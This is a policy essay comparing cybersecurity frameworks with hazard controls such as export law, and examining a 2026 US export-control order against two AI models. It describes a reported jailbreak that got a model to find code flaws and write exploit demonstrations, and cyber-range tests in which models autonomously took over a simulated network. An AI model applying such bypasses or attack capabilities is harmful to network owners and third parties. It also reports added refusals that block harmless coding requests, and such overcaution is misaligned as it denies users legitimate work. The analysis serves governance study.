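# Export controls, select-agent rules and weapons nonproliferation as precedents for controlling dangerous AI capabilities

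## Protecting an asset and controlling a hazard

Governments restrict a small number of goods, materials and kinds of knowledge because of what people could do with them. Exporters need licences for some machine tools and software, laboratories must register before they keep certain pathogens, international inspectors visit chemical plants, and other inspectors keep count of nuclear material. For about a decade, researchers have asked whether similar rules could govern artificial intelligence models, some of which can now carry out cyberattacks or help with parts of making a weapon. The obvious alternative is cybersecurity, which has mature frameworks that companies already apply to the computers their models run on.

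The word "security" tends to cover two different jobs. Asset protection means managing risk to an organisation's own systems, data and operations. Hazard control means restricting who may hold, use or receive a thing because of the harm it can do to others. An organisation can succeed at the first and still fail at the second. Suppose that an AI developer runs a model on perfectly secure servers, and over several weeks a paying customer gets real help from the model with building a weapon, which he then uses. No one breaches the servers or steals anything, and the developer's systems work throughout, but the weapon hurts people who have never dealt with the company.

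Protecting an asset and controlling a hazard differ in who would suffer the harm. Asset protection mainly guards against harm to the organisation itself and to people who depend on it, such as customers whose records it keeps. In hazard control, the victim could be anyone, and is usually a stranger to whoever holds the dangerous thing. A stolen vial of anthrax would cost a laboratory almost nothing, but governments regulate anthrax because it could harm the public.

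Asset protection and hazard control also differ in what triggers a duty. An organisation that protects assets acts because it has something of value that is under threat. Under a hazard control, the duty begins when someone holds, uses or passes on a controlled item, meaning the object, substance, information or capability to which a regime's duties apply. The duty applies even if no theft or intrusion has occurred, so a laboratory with a spotless record must still register.

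For the paying customer, the main difference is who may refuse access. An owner protecting an asset decides who counts as an authorised user, and this customer was authorised. Under a hazard control, the owner's consent is not enough. A company with a willing buyer for a controlled chemical may still need approval from a government, which can block the sale.

The more familiar distinction between safety and security differs from the one between protecting an asset and controlling a hazard. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates safety from security by intent. It assigns unintended failures to safety and attacks or deliberate misuse to security, which would make the weapon customer a security problem. *Security-First AI* (2025) defines security as protecting the system from attack and corruption, and safety as ensuring that the system works as intended and does no inadvertent harm. The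 customer fits neither of these definitions neatly, because he did not attack the system and his request was deliberate.

### Weights, access and model safeguards

A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most users have only remote access. They send requests over a network to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back only the answer. The developer keeps the weights and can also read the requests, change the model or close a user's account.

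Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Once someone else has a copy, the developer has none of those powers over it, and the new holder can fine-tune it (train it further) for their own purposes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether developers can train highly capable models that nobody could fine-tune or trick into doing dangerous tasks, which would allow the models to be released openly without that risk.

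Model safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks meant to stop harmful use. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past them. Neither changes what the underlying model can do. In 2026, the US developer Anthropic released one model under two names. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the general public got Claude Fable 5, with model safeguards, while a narrower group got Claude Mythos 5, with some of them lifted. Safeguards can also distort measurements of capability. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes an index of biological capability on which some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers have added refusals. A low score can therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

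### A dangerous capability, measured

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would materially help cause severe harm, such as aiding weapons development or a cyberattack. It is hard to decide how much help counts as material. Developers do this by setting capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous capability at which extra duties begin. Cyberattack capability is the easiest to quantify, because a tester can build a network and measure how far the model gets.

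The UK government's AI Security Institute tested AI models' ability to attack a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

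The conditions favoured the attacker. The testers told the model to attack and gave it network access. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that limit. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has given it access. The test does not show how it would perform against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

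That limit did not last long. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A real attack of this sort would harm the owner of the target network, and Anthropic's own servers could remain secure throughout.

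Biology is harder to measure. A model that finds a software flaw can act on it directly, but SecureBio points out that a biological attack requires someone to obtain materials, get access to equipment and make the procedures work in a laboratory. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous help to appear along a spectrum of "uplift", the extent to which a model helps a user identify, design, obtain or modify a pathogen or toxin that could cause mass harm. The weapon customer stands for cases all along that spectrum, from one where the model saved him an afternoon in a library to one where he could not have managed without it.

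### What a cybersecurity framework covers

NIST (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a catalogue of outcomes that an organisation of any size can work towards. It leaves the method open, and organisations may adopt it voluntarily or because a government policy obliges them to. The outcomes fall under six functions:

- **Govern:** set a strategy for cybersecurity risk and assign responsibility for it.
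- **Identify:** take stock of assets, suppliers and risks.
- **Protect:** put defences in place, such as access control and staff training.
- **Detect:** find possible attacks and compromises.
- **Respond:** contain and investigate an incident.
- **Recover:** restore the assets and operations that the incident damaged.

NIST describes assets by their usefulness to their owner, as the data, hardware, software, systems, facilities, services and people "that enable the organization to achieve business purposes". The organisation manages them according to their importance to its objectives. Much of the work under Protect aims to preserve the confidentiality of information (only people who should see it can), its integrity (it stays accurate and unaltered) and its availability (people can reach it when they need it). The weapon customer damaged none of these, since no secret leaked, no record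 changed and the service stayed up.

NIST is now adapting the framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), covers three areas of work: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The project's web page, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, describes the corresponding risks as affecting "an organization's operational risk". The work on thwarting attacks comes closest to dangerous capabilities, but it addresses them from the position of an organisation that might be a target.

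### Four hazard controls

Export controls require sellers to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or people. *Mind the Gap* (2024) explains that governments use them to limit both the spread of weapons of mass destruction and destabilising build-ups of conventional weapons and dual-use technologies, which have civilian and military uses.

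The US select agent program covers pathogens and toxins that the federal government lists as severe threats to human, animal or plant health. A laboratory must register with federal authorities before possessing, using or transferring any of them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and gives an international organisation in The Hague the power to inspect. Under its general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the holder intends it for permitted purposes and its type and quantity fit those purposes.

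Nuclear safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They are unrelated to model safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept nuclear safeguards.

### The argument from precedent

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested drawing lessons from chemistry, biology, cryptography and nuclear technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by adapting methods that states have used for fissile material, chemical weapons and biological agents. In AI governance, non-proliferation typically means controls on chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) observes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*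 (2025) traces the beginnings of such a regime to the export controls of October 2022. Models are a newer target. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to two of them, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* recounts.

The argument for treating models as hazards has four premises:

1. A model's capabilities can harm third parties while the developer's systems are intact.
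2. Cybersecurity frameworks direct an organisation to protect what it owns.
3. Hazard controls restrict the source of harm itself.
4. The conditions that make hazard controls work also hold for AI models.

If all four hold, hazard controls look like a better fit for dangerous capabilities than cybersecurity frameworks do.

Premise 1 is only that such harm can happen, which is easy to grant. The disagreement is about how much a model adds. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI poses misuse risks. They add that automated tools have been better than unaided humans at finding software flaws for years, that anyone could download those tools, and that defenders benefited more from them than attackers did.

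Some of the framework's own wording counts against Premise 2. One outcome under Identify is that the organisation understands the cybersecurity risk to "the organization, assets, and individuals", and NIST does not limit those individuals to staff or customers. Protecting an asset and controlling a hazard also overlap somewhat. Theft of model weights harms the developer and may endanger other people, so securing the weights serves both purposes. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts information security among its non-proliferation measures for this reason, and calls the weights "core intellectual assets" in the same passage.

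Premise 3 is close to a definition, but the source of harm is still open to question. Kapoor and Narayanan object that restricting model releases burdens the companies that build a tool, while the harm comes from the people who misuse it.

Premise 4 draws the most criticism, partly because it combines several conditions. The controlled item must be definable and hard to make or copy, few enough people must hold it for an authority to know who they are, and an outsider must have some way to check. Kapoor and Narayanan deny that AI has anything like enriched uranium, the physical bottleneck that made nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable. The core techniques are well known, and by their estimate publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* compares AI with cryptography, which is also immaterial, runs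 on general-purpose hardware and has many legitimate uses, and which governments struggled to regulate through export control. Supporters of premise 4 reply that computing power is a bottleneck, and that most of it, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, sits in large data centres.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. Critics of the analogy cite AI's general-purpose character, the difficulty of detecting it, the role of private actors in developing it, disagreement about its risks, and the speed of change. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful without being a close match, because it is informative to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This supports studying precedents, but it does not establish premise 4, which requires the conditions themselves to carry over.

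Someone could also accept all four premises and still prefer another policy. The argument compares hazard controls only with cybersecurity frameworks, but Kapoor and Narayanan favour what they call resilience: screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people who report software flaws, and strengthening the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. They concede that restricting access might help in the short run, but if it would delay the capability's spread by only a few months, they would put the effort into preparing for that spread.

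## How export law controls knowledge

Premise 4 requires a controlled item that an authority can define. US export law has controlled knowledge for decades, even though knowledge seems hard to control because people can copy it for free and carry it across borders in their heads. The law does this by defining "information" narrowly enough that an official can say whether a particular conversation needs a licence.

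Two US departments administer most export controls. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List, together with related data and services. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR are best known for controlling dual-use goods, but according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything in the United States and every item of US origin wherever it is, except items that another department controls exclusively and certain public information. Even a garden hose is subject to the EAR, though that does not mean that anyone needs a licence to export one.

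To find out whether it needs a licence, an exporter first classifies its item. The Commerce Control List has ten categories, such as electronics or sensors, each divided into five groups lettered A to E. An item's classification number begins with its category and group, so 3A001 covers certain electronic components and 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing them. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as "EAR99".

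Each entry on the list has reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. Whether an export needs a licence depends on those reasons and on the destination. A licence exception may waive the requirement for particular goods, recipients or uses.

End-use controls can require a licence for an item that would otherwise not need one. According to BIS's *Control Policy*, nobody may send any item subject to the EAR to certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons activities without authorisation. This includes EAR99 items, so an exporter who knows that a garden hose is going to a chemical weapons plant needs a licence.

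### What counts as technology

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines technology as "information necessary for the 'development,' 'production,' 'use,' operation, installation, maintenance" or repair of an item, among other activities. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a spoken remark or something a visitor works out by looking at a machine. It counts as technology only if it helps people make or run some product or program, and information outside the definition is not subject to the EAR.

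Most technology in this broad sense needs no licence. The main controls apply to technology that is "required" for a listed item, under a provision reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*. BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. A manufacturer using production techniques A, B and C can reach at most 399 MHz, while one who adds techniques D and E can reach 400. Only D and E are "required", because they are "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the threshold. A, B and C are not subject to this control, even though the controlled product can't be made without them.

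"Required" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary English. It excludes general know-how, even if the product can't be made without it, and covers only the knowledge that brings a product up to the controlled level. D and E stay controlled even if the manufacturer also uses them in other products.

This is close to the problem of uplift. A model's help with a weapon might consist mostly of textbook chemistry plus one step that the user could not have worked out, and a rule built on "required" would control that step but not the textbook chemistry. But the 400 MHz example works because the threshold is a number. Some entries on the control list have no number, and for those BIS relies on the ordinary meaning of the entry. The narrow test then becomes very broad. For military aircraft, it covers any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use", regardless of the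 technology's significance.

### Release and deemed export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (15 CFR 734.13) defines exports to include both sending an item out of the country and "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The second kind, called a deemed export, is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing has crossed a border.

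Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release can happen in conversation or in writing, or when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code. Glancing at a sealed cabinet is not a release, because it does not reveal how to build what is inside. Anyone who uses a password or decryption key to cause a release needs the same authorisation as for exporting the technology.

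The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which machines execute. The distinction makes sense if the concern is what the recipient learns. A programmer who reads source code can see how the program works and rebuild or change it, whereas someone who only runs the object code usually does not learn how to make another. A foreign engineer in Boston may therefore receive a controlled program in object code without a deemed export. Emailing her the same file after she has returned to her own country is an ordinary export, because the rule for ordinary exports covers both kinds of code.

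### The exclusion for fundamental research

American laboratories have many foreign researchers, so a strict deemed-export rule could make any seminar an offence. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in 1985, set the policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification where national security required control. The EAR implements this policy through an exclusion for fundamental research.

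BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines such research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Technology or software from this research is not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. A sponsor may review a manuscript before publication to protect a patent, if the delay is temporary. If the institution decides to keep the results proprietary, they can become subject to the EAR.

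The exclusion does not depend on how dangerous the results are. An alarming discovery that a university intends to publish is not subject to the EAR, while a harmless manufacturing technique that a company keeps secret may be. This was reasonable for basic science, because the government wanted the benefits of openness and could classify the research it wanted kept secret, but it means that the exclusion is a poor guide to what is hazardous.

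The exclusion also covers only what the research produces, so controlled technology brought into the laboratory for the research stays controlled.

### A student, a machine and a data sheet

Suppose a foreign doctoral student works in a US laboratory on a student visa. Her professor shows her a machine on the Commerce Control List, production data for it that the manufacturer supplied in confidence for the project, and a published paper about it. Exporting the production data to her home country would need a licence.

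Just showing her the machine needs no licence, because the machine stays in the United States and the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code. The professor might need one to take off the casing and explain the design, or to train her to run the machine. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, lists hands-on training as a release when it involves "use" technology for controlled equipment. BIS defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. Exporters commonly take the "and" literally, so that information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six. On that reading, the professor can teach her which buttons to press without a licence, unless the relevant list entry names operation on its own.

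Sharing the production data does need a licence, assuming the data is "required" in the sense above and no exception applies. Handing her the data sheet is a written release. The fundamental research exclusion does not cover the data, because it was an input to the project rather than a result. The University of Hawaii warns its researchers that a project's output may be open to everyone while the sponsor's input data remains restricted.

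The paper needs no licence, because BIS's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes published information from the EAR. If the paper includes figures from the data sheet, the professor can share those too.

### Nationality as the test

The student's intentions did not matter. The professor could show her everything if she were a US citizen or permanent resident, or came from a country to which the data could go without a licence.

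Deemed export controls are meant to prevent diversion. Without them, a company barred from sending a blueprint to a country could hand it to a visitor who flies home the next day. A person's nationality determines only whether a licence application is necessary, and BIS then assesses the individual. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) call for the person's passport, visa, details of any military service and a résumé with every gap explained, as well as the applicant's plan for keeping the technology from other people. BIS's stated policy is to approve the licence if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the conditions.

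Critics object that nationality is a crude proxy for risk. A permanent resident who plans to sell the data needs no licence to see it, while a foreign student who opposes her government and never intends to return does. The two regimes also define nationality differently. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the EAR count only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, whereas the ITAR count every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. An Iranian engineer who becomes a Canadian citizen is therefore Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Iranian under the ITAR.

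These rules mainly serve to keep technology from particular foreign governments. Nationality is a defensible proxy for that purpose, because officials can check a passport but not a person's intentions. It works much less well for a dangerous capability, because anyone could cause the harm. If the weapon customer from the opening example is a US citizen, his conversations with the model involve no deemed export.

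Other jurisdictions define exports differently. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation treats electronic transmission of controlled technology to a destination outside the EU as an export, but it has no general deemed-export rule, so location matters more than nationality. A separate provision on technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses can apply to help given inside the EU to a visitor who lives elsewhere. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, is closer to the American model because it covers both transfers out of the country and the provision of controlled items, including technical data, by Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign ones.

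### Letters and penalties

Control lists take time to amend, so when Commerce wants a restriction sooner, it can send a company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) traces this power to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they often precede public rules. The article treats the order that Anthropic received in June 2026 as an unprecedentedly broad use of the same power.

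BIS can use this power with few formalities. One version appears in *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give specific notice. The notice can be oral if a written version follows within two working days. BIS can also "inform" everyone by publishing a notice, as it has for some work on advanced chip production in certain countries. Its stated ground was that the work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, though the connection between a chip factory and such a weapon can be quite loose.

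The letters let a government act on a new hazard before anyone has written a list entry for it. But the government does not publish them, so competitors with a similar product cannot tell what triggered the restriction or whether they are next, and outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

The government can punish anyone who disobeys a letter. Under the 2018 Act, a wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil fine is $300,000, which the government raises with inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting.

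### Rules that control help

Two further rules apply to assistance rather than information about a product, so they better match people's worries about AI models.

The ITAR rule concerns "defense services". The eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service*, as in force in June 2026, defines these to include assisting or training foreign persons, in the United States or abroad, to design, make, repair or use military items. They also include military training of foreign forces, even by correspondence course or informal advice. The information need not be secret. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns faculty that using public-domain information to train or aid a foreign military unit is a defense service. For example, a professor could need a licence to teach a foreign army the contents of a navigation paper that was published without one.

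A proposed rule from the State Department (2024) would broaden the present definition, which mostly depends on a link to a military item, to include some intelligence and military assistance that involves no such item. The department reasoned that this help can destabilise a region as much as a shipment of weapons can. The rule would also state expressly that consulting counts as assistance and that the definition covers cyber services that disable or degrade a military system. The new entries follow a "catch and release" approach, with a broad description followed by specific exceptions. The definition in force in June 2026 did not yet include these changes.

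The other rule, § 744.6 of the EAR, forbids any "U.S. person" to "support" certain activities without a licence. These include making or maintaining nuclear explosive devices or missiles in specified countries, and chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. "Support" includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such an activity. The rule applies even if no controlled technology changes hands. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) describes the section as reaching "activities unrelated to exports". BIS will refuse a licence if the support would make a material contribution to weapons work, and a licence would not excuse a crime.

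Unlike the deemed-export rule, which depends on the recipient's nationality, § 744.6 depends on the nationality or location of the person giving the help and the purpose of the person receiving it. It applies to any "U.S. person", which means citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone in the country. If a chemist at the AI developer had knowingly talked the weapon customer through a synthesis by telephone, the chemist would have needed a licence, even if every fact was in a library.

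The EAR once went further and treated expertise as something a person exports. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), applying "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" abroad counted as a release. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) replaced that definition, and the current definition has no such clause.

### A document or an adviser?

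Whether these rules suit an AI model depends partly on what a model resembles. A model is arguably like a document, because it is a stored file, its answers are text, and reading an answer is similar to looking up a page. On this view, the legal test should be whether the text contains "required" technology and whether someone has released it to a foreign person.

A model gives its user something closer to an adviser's help than to a manual, because it responds to that user's equipment, mistakes and next question. For a customer who wants a weapon, much of its value could lie in choosing and ordering facts that are individually public, or in working out why his last attempt failed. Checking each answer for controlled technology might then find nothing, as it would with the chemist's telephone call. The rules on defense services and support exist because assistance can matter even when the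 information is freely available.

A developer might prefer a third comparison, to a company that rents out computing power. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2009 BIS opinion that such a company is not the exporter when its customer creates technology on the machines and sends it abroad. This reasoning fits customers who bring their own expertise, so it applies poorly to a service that supplies expertise along with the computing power.

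The adviser comparison is difficult to apply to a model because § 744.6 depends on what someone knows. A model is not a "U.S. person", so any duty has to fall on the developer, whose employees may not have read the conversation. The EAR count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and a company cannot avoid its duty by deliberately ignoring the facts. But a developer with millions of users can honestly be ignorant of one of them, whereas the chemist on the telephone could not be ignorant of the person being advised. BIS could get around this problem with an is-informed notice, which can require a licence for an activity that "could involve" support. From then on, the developer's ignorance about a particular customer would be no defence.

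## Is using an AI model an export?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours the company switched off both models for every customer. Whether the department had the power to do this depends on what the alleged export was. When a developer sells the use of a model, export law might control three things. The first is the weights, a file that the developer could send abroad. The second is remote access, which lets a customer use the model while that file stays where it is. The third is the outputs, the individual answers that the model sends to the customer, some of which might contain controlled technology.

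### The weights

Export law applies most easily to a model's weights. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

BIS added model weights to its control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger rule on chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, control number 4E091 covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations, counting both initial and later training. Sending their weights anywhere in the world required a licence. BIS would presume approval for 17 listed partners of the United States, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and for companies headquartered there, and presume denial for almost everyone else.

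The rule was less strict about deemed exports. Permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country needed no licence, whatever their nationality, so an Indian engineer on the permanent staff of a Californian developer could have kept working with its model weights.

Open-weight models were outside the entry because published technology is not subject to the EAR. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model, so the threshold would rise whenever someone published a model trained with more. Controlling a model achieves little if anyone can download an equivalent one, but the exemption assumes that two models trained with the same number of operations are about equally dangerous.

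Each category on the control list puts software in group D and technology in group E, so BIS classified weights as technology when it listed them under 4E091. This brought them under the deemed-export rule. Weights could plausibly count as object code, which that rule does not cover, since computers execute them and people cannot read them. Because BIS had applied the rule to weights, it needed the exemption for permanent staff so that laboratories could keep working.

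Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it, and never did. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal removal of 4E091 to 19 November 2026, so the entry was still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

Enforcing it would not have affected ordinary users of Fable 5, who never receive the weights, or the weapon customer, who got all his help through remote access. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would mainly affect a developer's own foreign staff, possibly including the researchers the developer needs to fix whatever worries the government.

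### The letter of 12 June

The government was already preparing a voluntary process for new models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a mechanism for AI companies to cooperate with the government on deploying their most advanced models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Federal agencies had until August to set up a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before that process existed.

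Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that until further notice the company would need a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter from a copy seen by Bloomberg News and reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. Unlike 4E091, it made no exception for the developer's own employees.

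Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees some public basis for finding such a risk, given the models' reported offensive capabilities, but no precedent for using that risk to justify a licence requirement covering every foreign person.

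A Canadian programmer seems an odd target for a rule about Chinese and Russian spies. The government could answer that a Russian spy can open an account under a Canadian name, and that this is more likely because Anthropic can't check nationality. That is a reasonable argument for checking customers' identities, but a weaker one for cutting off foreign employees, whose identities Anthropic already knew.

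Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 sets out for identifying an emerging technology. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had first requested a voluntary fix. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

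### Two accounts of a jailbreak

Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which carries a Reuters report based on Lutnick's letter. Lutnick named this risk in the letter but gave no evidence for it.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. A "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that Sacks said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer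 product ahead of safety.

Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It also said that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company argued that a general standard of recalling models over findings this narrow would halt nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

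On 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions the earlier request that Sacks says the company refused.

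Much of this is compatible, because code that exploits a real flaw is a working part of a cyber weapon and also something security staff write to check whether a flaw matters. The disagreement is over whether it matters that other models can write such code too. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) separates two tests. The incremental-risk test depends on what a model adds to the tools an adversary already has. Under the capability-based test, having the sensitive capability is enough to justify control. Anthropic's defence works only under the incremental-risk test. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the capability-based test, because nobody can recall a capability after it has spread, and waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late.

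On the public record, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this demonstration, because it named the models that could repeat it and outsiders can try them. The broader worry about future bypasses is harder to dismiss. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so an official might have cared more about what the next bypass would produce than about what the first one did. Anthropic replies that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's model safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, but it concedes that somebody will probably find one eventually.

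Another concern may have prompted the letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer describes a related report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that report rests on a single source. Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. If the government was worried about links to China, that would explain the choice of a military-intelligence provision much better than the jailbreak does.

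### How the controls ended

The controls were lifted in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list covers more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

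Fable 5 stayed blocked, even though it had more model safeguards than Mythos 5, which was back in use. This makes sense only if the government cared most about who was using the model. It knew who the Mythos 5 users were, while Fable 5 was meant for anyone with an account.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, at first only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It limited the release at the government's request, without a letter, and called the arrangement a short-term step while it and the government worked out a process under the executive order. Axios reports that OpenAI had also called the government's reviews unsustainable.

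On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the withdrawal rested on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, work with the government on the release of current and future models, and disclose malicious use of the two models. Commerce reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

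Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, by Anthropic's figures, but it also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new model safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

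None of these terms concerns nationality or destination, which an export licence normally depends on. The government got better model safeguards and a say in future releases by using export law as leverage.

### Whether access is a release

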